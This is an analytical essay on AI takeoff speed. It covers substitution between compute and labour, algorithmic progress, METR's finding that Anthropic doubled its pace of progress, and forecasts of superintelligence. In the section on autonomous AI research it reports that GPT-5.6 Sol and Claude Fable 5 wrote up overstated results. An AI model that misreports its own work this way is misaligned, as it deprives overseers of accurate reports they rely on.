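Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing power replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily replace labour with computing power will buy more computing power per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage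 by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. It equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so there is a ceiling if σ is below 1 and none if it is above 1.

In Whitfill and Wu's first version, σ is 2.58, well above 1. In the second, they assume that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

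The two versions give different results because one uses the price of computing power and the other uses the price of an experiment at the scale of the largest models. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from staff towards computing power. Computing power was getting cheaper, and when buyers spend a larger share of their budget on something as its price falls, this suggests that it can replace the alternative, here staff. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale was getting more expensive. If the companies spent a larger share on computing power even as the price of what they needed rose, this suggests that they couldn't do without it.

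Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu's only evidence for the split between research and training was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went into experiments would make the ratio nine to one, although the two figures may define training differently. The first estimate depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe this as a similar result, but a σ below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights the ceiling would be around 300, which would make little difference early in a takeoff.

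Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, and that seems right. They also come from years when people did almost all the research.

Even with no ceiling, fixed computing power would weaken the feedback loop. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the case in which ρ is 0. The returns to research, r, must then be multiplied by labour's share of research spending, which they put at about a third. Their figures, based on OpenAI's growth in staff and computing, imply an r of about 0.95, so the adjusted value is about 0.3, far below the 1 that acceleration requires. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that software has been improving about tenfold a year, much faster than the threefold rate used in that calculation. This would raise the adjusted value to about 0.7. Eth and Davidson allowed for fixed hardware by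 halving r rather than cutting it to about a third, which is one reason their range extends above 1.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

A shortage of computing power for training the final model could also limit takeoff. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. If researchers' ideas alone produced that gain, adding researchers should produce further gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested where the gain came from by training small language models with and without the period's main improvements. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. All of them together made a small model only about eight times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017.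 Adding published estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested still left the total gain below 100 times.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design behind today's language models, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. They extended these trends to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to Transformers accounts for 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7-fold. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the total, and both produce much larger gains at large scale than at small.

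This makes historical rates of progress misleading. If a company trained the same modern design every year, each time with more computing power, it would discover nothing new. Yet by Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, the efficiency of its models would rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, though not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Estimates of r based on such figures count gains that came from buying chips as research progress, so they would overstate how fast progress could go with computing power fixed.

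There are good reasons for caution about the size of the effect. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models, and Ho points out that the results depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of computing power. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* treated the effect of scale as negligible, because allowing for it hardly changed the fit to data on published models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found improvements that suit large scale because companies kept scaling up, and that they would look for other kinds if computing power stopped growing.

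A company with near-human AI would also already have enormous computing power. If its AI researchers found something as good as the Transformer, the company could use it at full scale straight away. Recognising such an idea might be harder, since one that helps only at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. If many of the best ideas are like that, large experiments are essential, and Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth.

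### Why the limit might bind late

Davidson accepts that computing power could limit an intelligence explosion but expects it to do so mainly in the later stages. One reason is that economists' estimates of ρ come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas a takeoff might multiply AI labour many thousands of times. That difference is a good reason to distrust any value of ρ, including both −0.4 and Davidson's own best guess of between −0.2 and 0.

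Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But finding out which new ways of working are better may also take experiments.

Economists' estimates also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. That is above the ceiling of 5.7 for a ρ of −0.4, and superhuman researchers should do better than the best human ones. If their guess is roughly right, a ρ of −0.4 is too pessimistic, but the survey was small and asked about a hypothetical company.

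Davidson's argument about more efficient experiments is more important. Research depends on experiments rather than on computing power itself, and Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same computing power. Both inputs to research then grow, which raises the limit on the speed-up.

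This fails if experiments have to keep pace with the largest models. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. That is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues may be right that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few old discoveries. If they are, that progress would have continued even if a shortage of large experiments had made new discoveries rarer.

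Davidson also finds the low limits on the speed-up implausible in themselves, because trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, abandon hopeless ones early and improve all the software involved. Davidson doubts that the resulting speed-up in research would be less than tenfold, and somewhat doubts that it would be less than thirtyfold. Davidson recognises that people who believe in a strong bottleneck will disagree.

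Finally, a shortage of computing power would stop the speed-up only if it blocked every route to better AI. AI researchers could switch to whichever route needs the fewest large experiments, such as improving training data or the tools around an existing model. However, gains from these routes may also run out soonest.

These arguments are good reasons to doubt a ceiling as low as 2 or 6, but much weaker reasons to think there is no ceiling. Whether there is one may not matter much early in a takeoff. With 100 times the labour, research goes 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if it is 0, but with 10,000 times the labour, the figures are 15 and 100.

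The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives roughly 15% to much the same event. A takeoff within months might need a far smaller increase.

### Data

Training AI systems takes data as well as computing power. Ho suspects that better data, rather than better algorithms, accounts for much of the recent progress, partly because models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. If Ho is right, computing power would limit takeoff less if AI systems can produce the data themselves, but data would be another bottleneck if people have to produce it.

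Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* presents both views on whether a shortage of data could slow AI progress. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, an AI can generate problems, keep the solutions that pass and train its successor on them. For other skills, Davidson expects AI researchers to invent algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. Such algorithms must be possible, because a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data Waymo needed for its driverless cars.

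Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI governance organisation, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Skills such as running a vast computing cluster or coordinating dozens of research projects are mostly in people's heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he says, collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt wouldn't work, and delays like these would lengthen takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, already sees a shortage of experts, such as the first-rate attackers the company needs to build environments that train models to resist malicious instructions.

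Part of Reed's objection is about reaching near-human AI. A system that does AI research as well as skilled people has already learned most of what that research requires, however it did so. It might still know little about making chips or running a company. The teenage driver proves that efficient learning is possible, but people have long studied human learning without working out how to reproduce it, and AI researchers might need more than a few months. So a shortage of data would mainly delay broad abilities.

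### Picking the low apples

Progress could also stall because AI runs out of ideas it is capable of having. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. AI picks quickly but reaches only a share *h*, the apples on the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

h × e^(−aX − bZ) + (1 − h) × e^(−aX)

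X is the money spent on human researchers, Z is the money spent on AI, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which each finds apples. If *h*, the share of the tree that AI can reach, is 0.4, AI can quickly pick the apples on the lower 40%, but only people can pick the rest, however much the company spends on AI. Running the AI a second time adds almost nothing. The best plan is to use AI first and then people, until a better model arrives that can reach higher. Progress then jumps with each new model instead of accelerating continuously.

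This fits what AI agents were doing in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had one work for two days on improving the training code of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy called the gains real but not ground-breaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of that level as fast as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the AI contributions saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method invented by people, saved 21%.

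METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used the same contest to estimate the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, agents were better value only up to budgets in the low thousands of dollars, while the whole contest took about $250,000 of human effort. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or anything newer, so the result is already out of date.

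How high AI can reach may change quickly. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI as good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in mathematics. AI has since settled some of the field's most famous problems. Near-human AI would, almost by definition, reach nearly the whole tree, and the model would then no longer predict a stall. The model is therefore more useful for the period before takeoff. Even in that period, Cunningham and Shetty think AI research could become self-sustaining if the tree has enough apples just above AI's present reach.

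### Experiments that could settle the question

Most of the evidence so far comes from records collected for other purposes. Ho and Whitfill propose that researchers run experiments instead. A company could randomly give its research teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. It could test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. It could also train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to find out how much of the progress came from data.

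The first experiment would have to change a team's resources drastically. By the CES formula, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if it is 0. No realistic study could detect that difference, although the first value implies a 5.7-fold ceiling and the second implies none. Cutting a team's computing power to 1% of its usual level would reduce output to about 4% of normal if ρ is −0.4, 6% if it is −0.2 and 10% if it is 0. A large enough study might detect those differences. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making such experiments cheaper by using AI labour in place of human labour. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. The answers would help to show which input is scarcer now, but they couldn't reveal a distant ceiling.

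Testing algorithms at full scale costs as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it. They would also have to repeat all the experiments as AI improves, because a more capable AI may need fewer tests to reach the same result.

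## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. For years, outsiders had relied mostly on public benchmarks and whatever AI companies chose to tell them, but in August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Readers can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

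### What METR measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's public AI tools, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

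The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out much of the uncertainty, which comes from METR's choice of which models to include and its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Most of the team settled on about 2, but METR would not have been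 surprised by 1.3 or 3.

It also matters whether progress got faster or jumped once, because a jump from one unusually large model is a poor guide to the next year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But there may have been both a jump and a faster rate. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well.

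All of these figures are for well-specified tasks, where an examiner can mark the answer, so they may be a poor guide to messier work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

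### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas because AI does the programming. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

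After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were too weak in 2024. Anthropic's scores showed a very similar change, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from the same training method a year later.

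This fits the public data well, as well as METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress stayed fast through 2026. A new training method can raise the rate of progress for a long time, as it apparently did at OpenAI, so a lasting change isn't proof that AI caused it. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted. If the training method is responsible, the pace should stay roughly where it is, but if AI is responsible, the pace should tend to rise as the AI gets better.

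Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

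METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Still, METR doesn't seem to have found what it expected, as Mowshowitz notes that its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

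Anthropic's estimates had been gradually rising towards the same number. The company's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up of less than double. According to Brinsa, the unpublished version had a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

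### Why people's own estimates are unreliable

Anthropic's employees estimated a much larger speedup. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, their average answer was that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR gave these polls little weight.

One reason is that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial using early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Newer models do seem to speed programmers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), but that doesn't make people better at judging by how much. In May 2026, METR responded to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. METR said the survey was little evidence of the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because such answers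 are often poorly calibrated.

Another reason is that AI can speed up people's work more than it increases the work's value. METR asked about speed and value separately in a survey of AI use, also from May 2026. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make twenty charts in an hour, which would have taken two working days by hand. That is a sixteenfold speed-up, but only two of the charts mattered, and without AI the researcher would have made only those two.

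Randomised trials avoid these problems but can underestimate uplift. METR lets programmers use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbids it on the rest. Programmers have become so used to AI that they keep certain tasks out of the trial. One told METR, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to tasks that would take 20 hours by hand. AI helps most on these missing tasks, so trials like this now tend to underestimate uplift, while surveys tend to overestimate it.

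Researchers can also count what people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a more than twofold uplift for the average Anthropic researcher, although others at METR disagree. Eight times the code need not mean eight times the research. If coding and everything else contribute equally, and combine as labour and computing power do in the previous section's formula when ρ is 0, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The gain may be smaller still if much of the extra code has little value. One reader replied to Kwa that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before.

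Counting discoveries measures research progress more directly than counting lines of code. In August 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public data to check whether language models have sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This method doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity, but it misses discoveries that AI companies keep secret, and a takeoff would begin at those companies.

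### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two, perhaps by a factor of ten. She thinks that treating the doubling as modest help badly underestimates AI's contribution. Her argument has three steps.

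AI systems improve through better algorithms (software) and more training compute (hardware). Training compute has not grown any faster than before, so software has to account for the whole acceleration. If software and hardware used to contribute equally, software must improve three times as fast as before to double total progress. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the possibility that AI did not cause all of the speed-up.

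Research also requires experiments, which need computing power that AI has not supplied. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important (ρ = 0). Research output is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. A company that doubles its pace will soon need more labour to maintain it, but its human workforce grows no faster than before. Several months into the acceleration, the uplift must therefore be higher than it was at the start. Cotra guesses it would be about ten, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

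The reasoning is sound, but every step enlarges any error in the starting figure. Suppose software and hardware used to contribute equally to progress, and AI caused the whole acceleration. METR would not have been surprised to find Anthropic progressing either 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. Cotra's first two steps turn the lower figure into a labour uplift of about 2.6 and the higher one into an uplift of 25.

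The assumption about experiments also matters. The table uses the previous section's formula to show by what factor a company must multiply its labour to speed up software progress by a given amount.

| Speed-up in software progress | ρ = 0 (Cotra) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 7.7 | 11 |
| 3 times | 9 | 12 | 22 |

So if computing power is a tighter bottleneck than Cotra assumes, the uplift is even larger today, but there is less room for it to speed up research. With a ρ of −0.4, for example, a company that has already reached 3 times its original pace could not double its pace again, however many AI researchers it added, because the ceiling is 5.7 times. A large uplift alone is therefore not a sign that progress is about to explode.

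Cotra finds it striking that the estimate of ten is so close to the twelve in the Slack polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that the match may well be luck. And if the Anthropic researcher who named hiring as the biggest cause is right, some of the extra labour is human.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra's essay is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Acceleration compounds when better AI speeds up researchers more, and they then produce still better AI. If researchers can now do a year's work in about a month, compounding should soon let them do it in less. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

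Whether AI could become superintelligent within a year depends on how far away superintelligence is and how much the pace of research rises. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next twelve months will bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace rises steadily and doubles again by the end of the year, they will bring about three. If it doubles every four months, they will bring nearly seven. So AI could become superintelligent within a year only if superintelligence was just two or three years away at the old pace, or if the pace quickly doubles several more times.

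METR's public data show a single increase in pace, and the scores since October 2025 fit a straight line reasonably well, though a steeper one than before. Yet over the same period, the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about four, in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues used, to twelve. If both figures are even roughly right, tripling the uplift did not visibly speed up progress. Cotra's own third step could explain this, since the extra labour may have gone into ideas that are harder to find. But that would undermine the extrapolation, which depends on each gain in uplift speeding up progress further.

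The extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive, could still turn out to be right. Recent models are few and their scores are noisy, so a rising pace could be hard to see. A point on the index may also be worth more than it used to be, so a steady pace could hide accelerating usefulness. And the effects of a better AI take time to show, because Anthropic may not finish training a new model until months after the AI first contributed to it. The extrapolation is a reason to take a rapid takeoff seriously, but it is a poor basis for predicting when one would happen.

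### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but argues that benchmarks make research look easier than it is, that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace, and that ideas are getting harder to find. Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down, which is close to Cotra's third step.

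Naam published this on 27 September 2026, more than five weeks before METR's report, and argued in part that there were no signs of a runaway acceleration. There are still none, but METR has since found good evidence of an acceleration, and its size provides a check on Naam's number.

The three-link loop of Cunningham and colleagues sustains itself if its strength, the product of the three elasticities, is above 1. Suppose the strength is 0.5. If people improve AI by 1%, the loop adds another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. So a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself still doubles the pace of progress. In general, a loop of strength *s* below 1 multiplies the pace by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*).

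Naam's estimate puts *s* between 0.1 and 0.2, and a loop like that would speed up progress by only 11 to 25%. If METR is right that progress has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase, AI on its own has made progress 1.8 times as fast, and *s* is about 0.44. The same sum gives 0.2 for a speed-up of 1.3 and 0.6 for a speed-up of 3. (Neither METR nor Naam has published these figures. They are new arithmetic, and they assume that the effects of the loop have had time to work through. If they haven't, the loop is stronger than this.)

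On these numbers, Naam probably underestimated the loop's strength but may well be right that it can't yet sustain itself. To do so, it would need to be a little over twice as strong, rather than the five to ten times Naam estimated. But if nostalgebraist is right about the training method, Naam's estimate could still be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated a gain of 9% per ECI point, below the threshold of about 15%, from a fourfold uplift over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The newer uplift figure allows an update, which is again new arithmetic, not theirs. The trend line in dprkay's version of METR's graph rises by 29 points a year, so three to six months of progress after Opus 4.8 would put Anthropic's best internal model of October about 7 to 15 points further ahead, or 23 to 31 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A twelvefold uplift over that distance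 averages between 8 and 11% a point, close to the earlier estimate.

The latest points matter more than the average. Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold uplift in 7 to 15 points is a gain of 8 to 17% a point, a range that includes the threshold. But this treats a twelvefold speedup in desk work as a twelvefold speedup in research. If experiments count for as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, the gain falls to 4 to 8% a point. That could still be enough to meet the threshold if algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, since the threshold would then be only about 7%.

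Both checks suggest that the loop is probably below the threshold, but not far below it. If the loop is getting stronger, there should be some warning, because progress would reach four times its old rate when *s* is 0.75 and ten times when *s* is 0.9, both before the acceleration could sustain itself. The warning might come late, because each cycle includes months of training.

### Research that AI can't yet do alone

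So far AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Two experiments in 2026 tested what happens when AI does research without human help.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI report a test of whether AI can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI to learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen this method. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars of computing time, but Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Fable only 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving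 the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether AI can invent one.

The comparison is hard on AI because the human method is a published success, and most human ideas fail too. A typical research team with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The AI systems' overstated results may matter more in practice, since a company that handed its research to such systems would have to check everything they reported.

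*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and AI agents were given six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both without hesitation.

The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When their own AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of doing better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than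 half of their budget for AI use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, that the reviewers knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and that some of their own team are well-known sceptics about rapid self-improvement. Some of the failures look fixable. An agent that fails to spend its budget may only need better software around it. Poor judgement about which ideas to pursue is more serious. It is harder to correct through training because nobody can tell for months whether a choice was right.

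These results are compatible with METR's, because AI can do a great deal of programming, testing and optimisation, where success is easy to check, while people still decide what is worth trying. Kirgis and colleagues warn that the tasks left to people could then limit the pace of research, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI did half of the work instantly and none of the rest, research would go only twice as fast. METR's doubling could be the start of a takeoff, or most of what AI can contribute until its judgement improves.

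Those who expect a rapid takeoff can answer this with Tadepalli's model, in which AI keeps taking over more of the tasks. That answer depends on AI learning research judgement about as readily as it learned to program. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models, which should show whether AI is learning it that readily.

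## How long do researchers expect the transition to superintelligence to take?

Forecasts range from months to decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. Some predict when a certain kind of AI will exist, some how fast AI will be improving by a given year, and some how long it will take to get from one kind of AI to another. The reassuring argument depends on the length of the transition, and we can't infer that length from a date alone, since superintelligence in 2030 could follow either three weeks or three years of near-human AI.

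Forecasters also use different starting points and endpoints for takeoff. For the same superintelligence arrival date, takeoff is longer if it starts when AI can write all of a company's code than if it starts when AI can do all of the company's research. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people might be counting down to, from the development of AI with particular abilities to human extinction.

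### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much AI would improve in the year after it could replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The estimate assumes that the company's computing power stays fixed and that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that the year would bring more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten years' worth.

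Three years of AI progress is a lot. It took about that long to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and about as long again to get from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. This time, progress would start from AI that already matches top experts at AI research.

The estimate comes from the standard growth model, with a limit on how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each of four inputs, drew values at random and counted how often the model produced three or ten years of progress.

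| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many times faster software improves as soon as AI does all the research | 2 to 32, median 8 | Questions put to a few researchers, and simple calculations |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Data on image recognition, heavily adjusted |
| Progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 years' worth | Mostly guesswork |
| How many times the pace doubles if the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6, median 0.3 | Assumption |

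Only the second input starts from a measured trend, and Davidson and Houlden adjust it heavily. They make much the same adjustments as Eth and Davidson, raising the figure for image recognition from 1.4 to 4 and then cutting it to 1.2. A different judgement at any of these steps could have moved the result below 1, where progress slows down.

To estimate the limits of software, they suppose that the first AI able to do all the research takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then guess how far human learning falls short of the best possible. For example, better teaching material might help by a factor of 3 to 300, and better communication between minds by a factor of 3 to 10. The highest guesses multiply to a factor of 10^14, which seems too high to them, so they use 10^10 instead.

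One fair complaint is that a formal model makes guesses like these look like measurements. Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations and advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The model also makes it hard to see which guess matters most.

A simple calculation shows that it is the first. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent AI progress and computing power the other half. With computing power fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. Now suppose there were no feedback at all, so that the pace jumped once, when AI took over the research, and then stayed the same. The chance of three years' progress in one would simply be the chance that the initial speed-up is more than sixfold. Using Davidson and Houlden's own range for that input,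 the results are as follows. (The last column is new arithmetic, not theirs.)

| Progress | Within | Full model | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback loop barely changes the odds of a takeoff within a year, because the cases in which it speeds up progress roughly cancel out those in which it slows progress down. It matters much more for the odds of a takeoff within four months.

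So the 60% depends mainly on how much faster research would go on the day AI took it over, and the evidence about that is thin. One source is a survey that asked five researchers directly how much faster AI progress would be. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, averaging 5. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure than most of their methods suggested, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

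They conclude that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

### The "AI 2027" forecast and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) became the best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff. In its detailed scenario, AI goes from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence during 2027. After many readers took the title as a firm prediction, the group added a note saying that 2027 was only the most likely single year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

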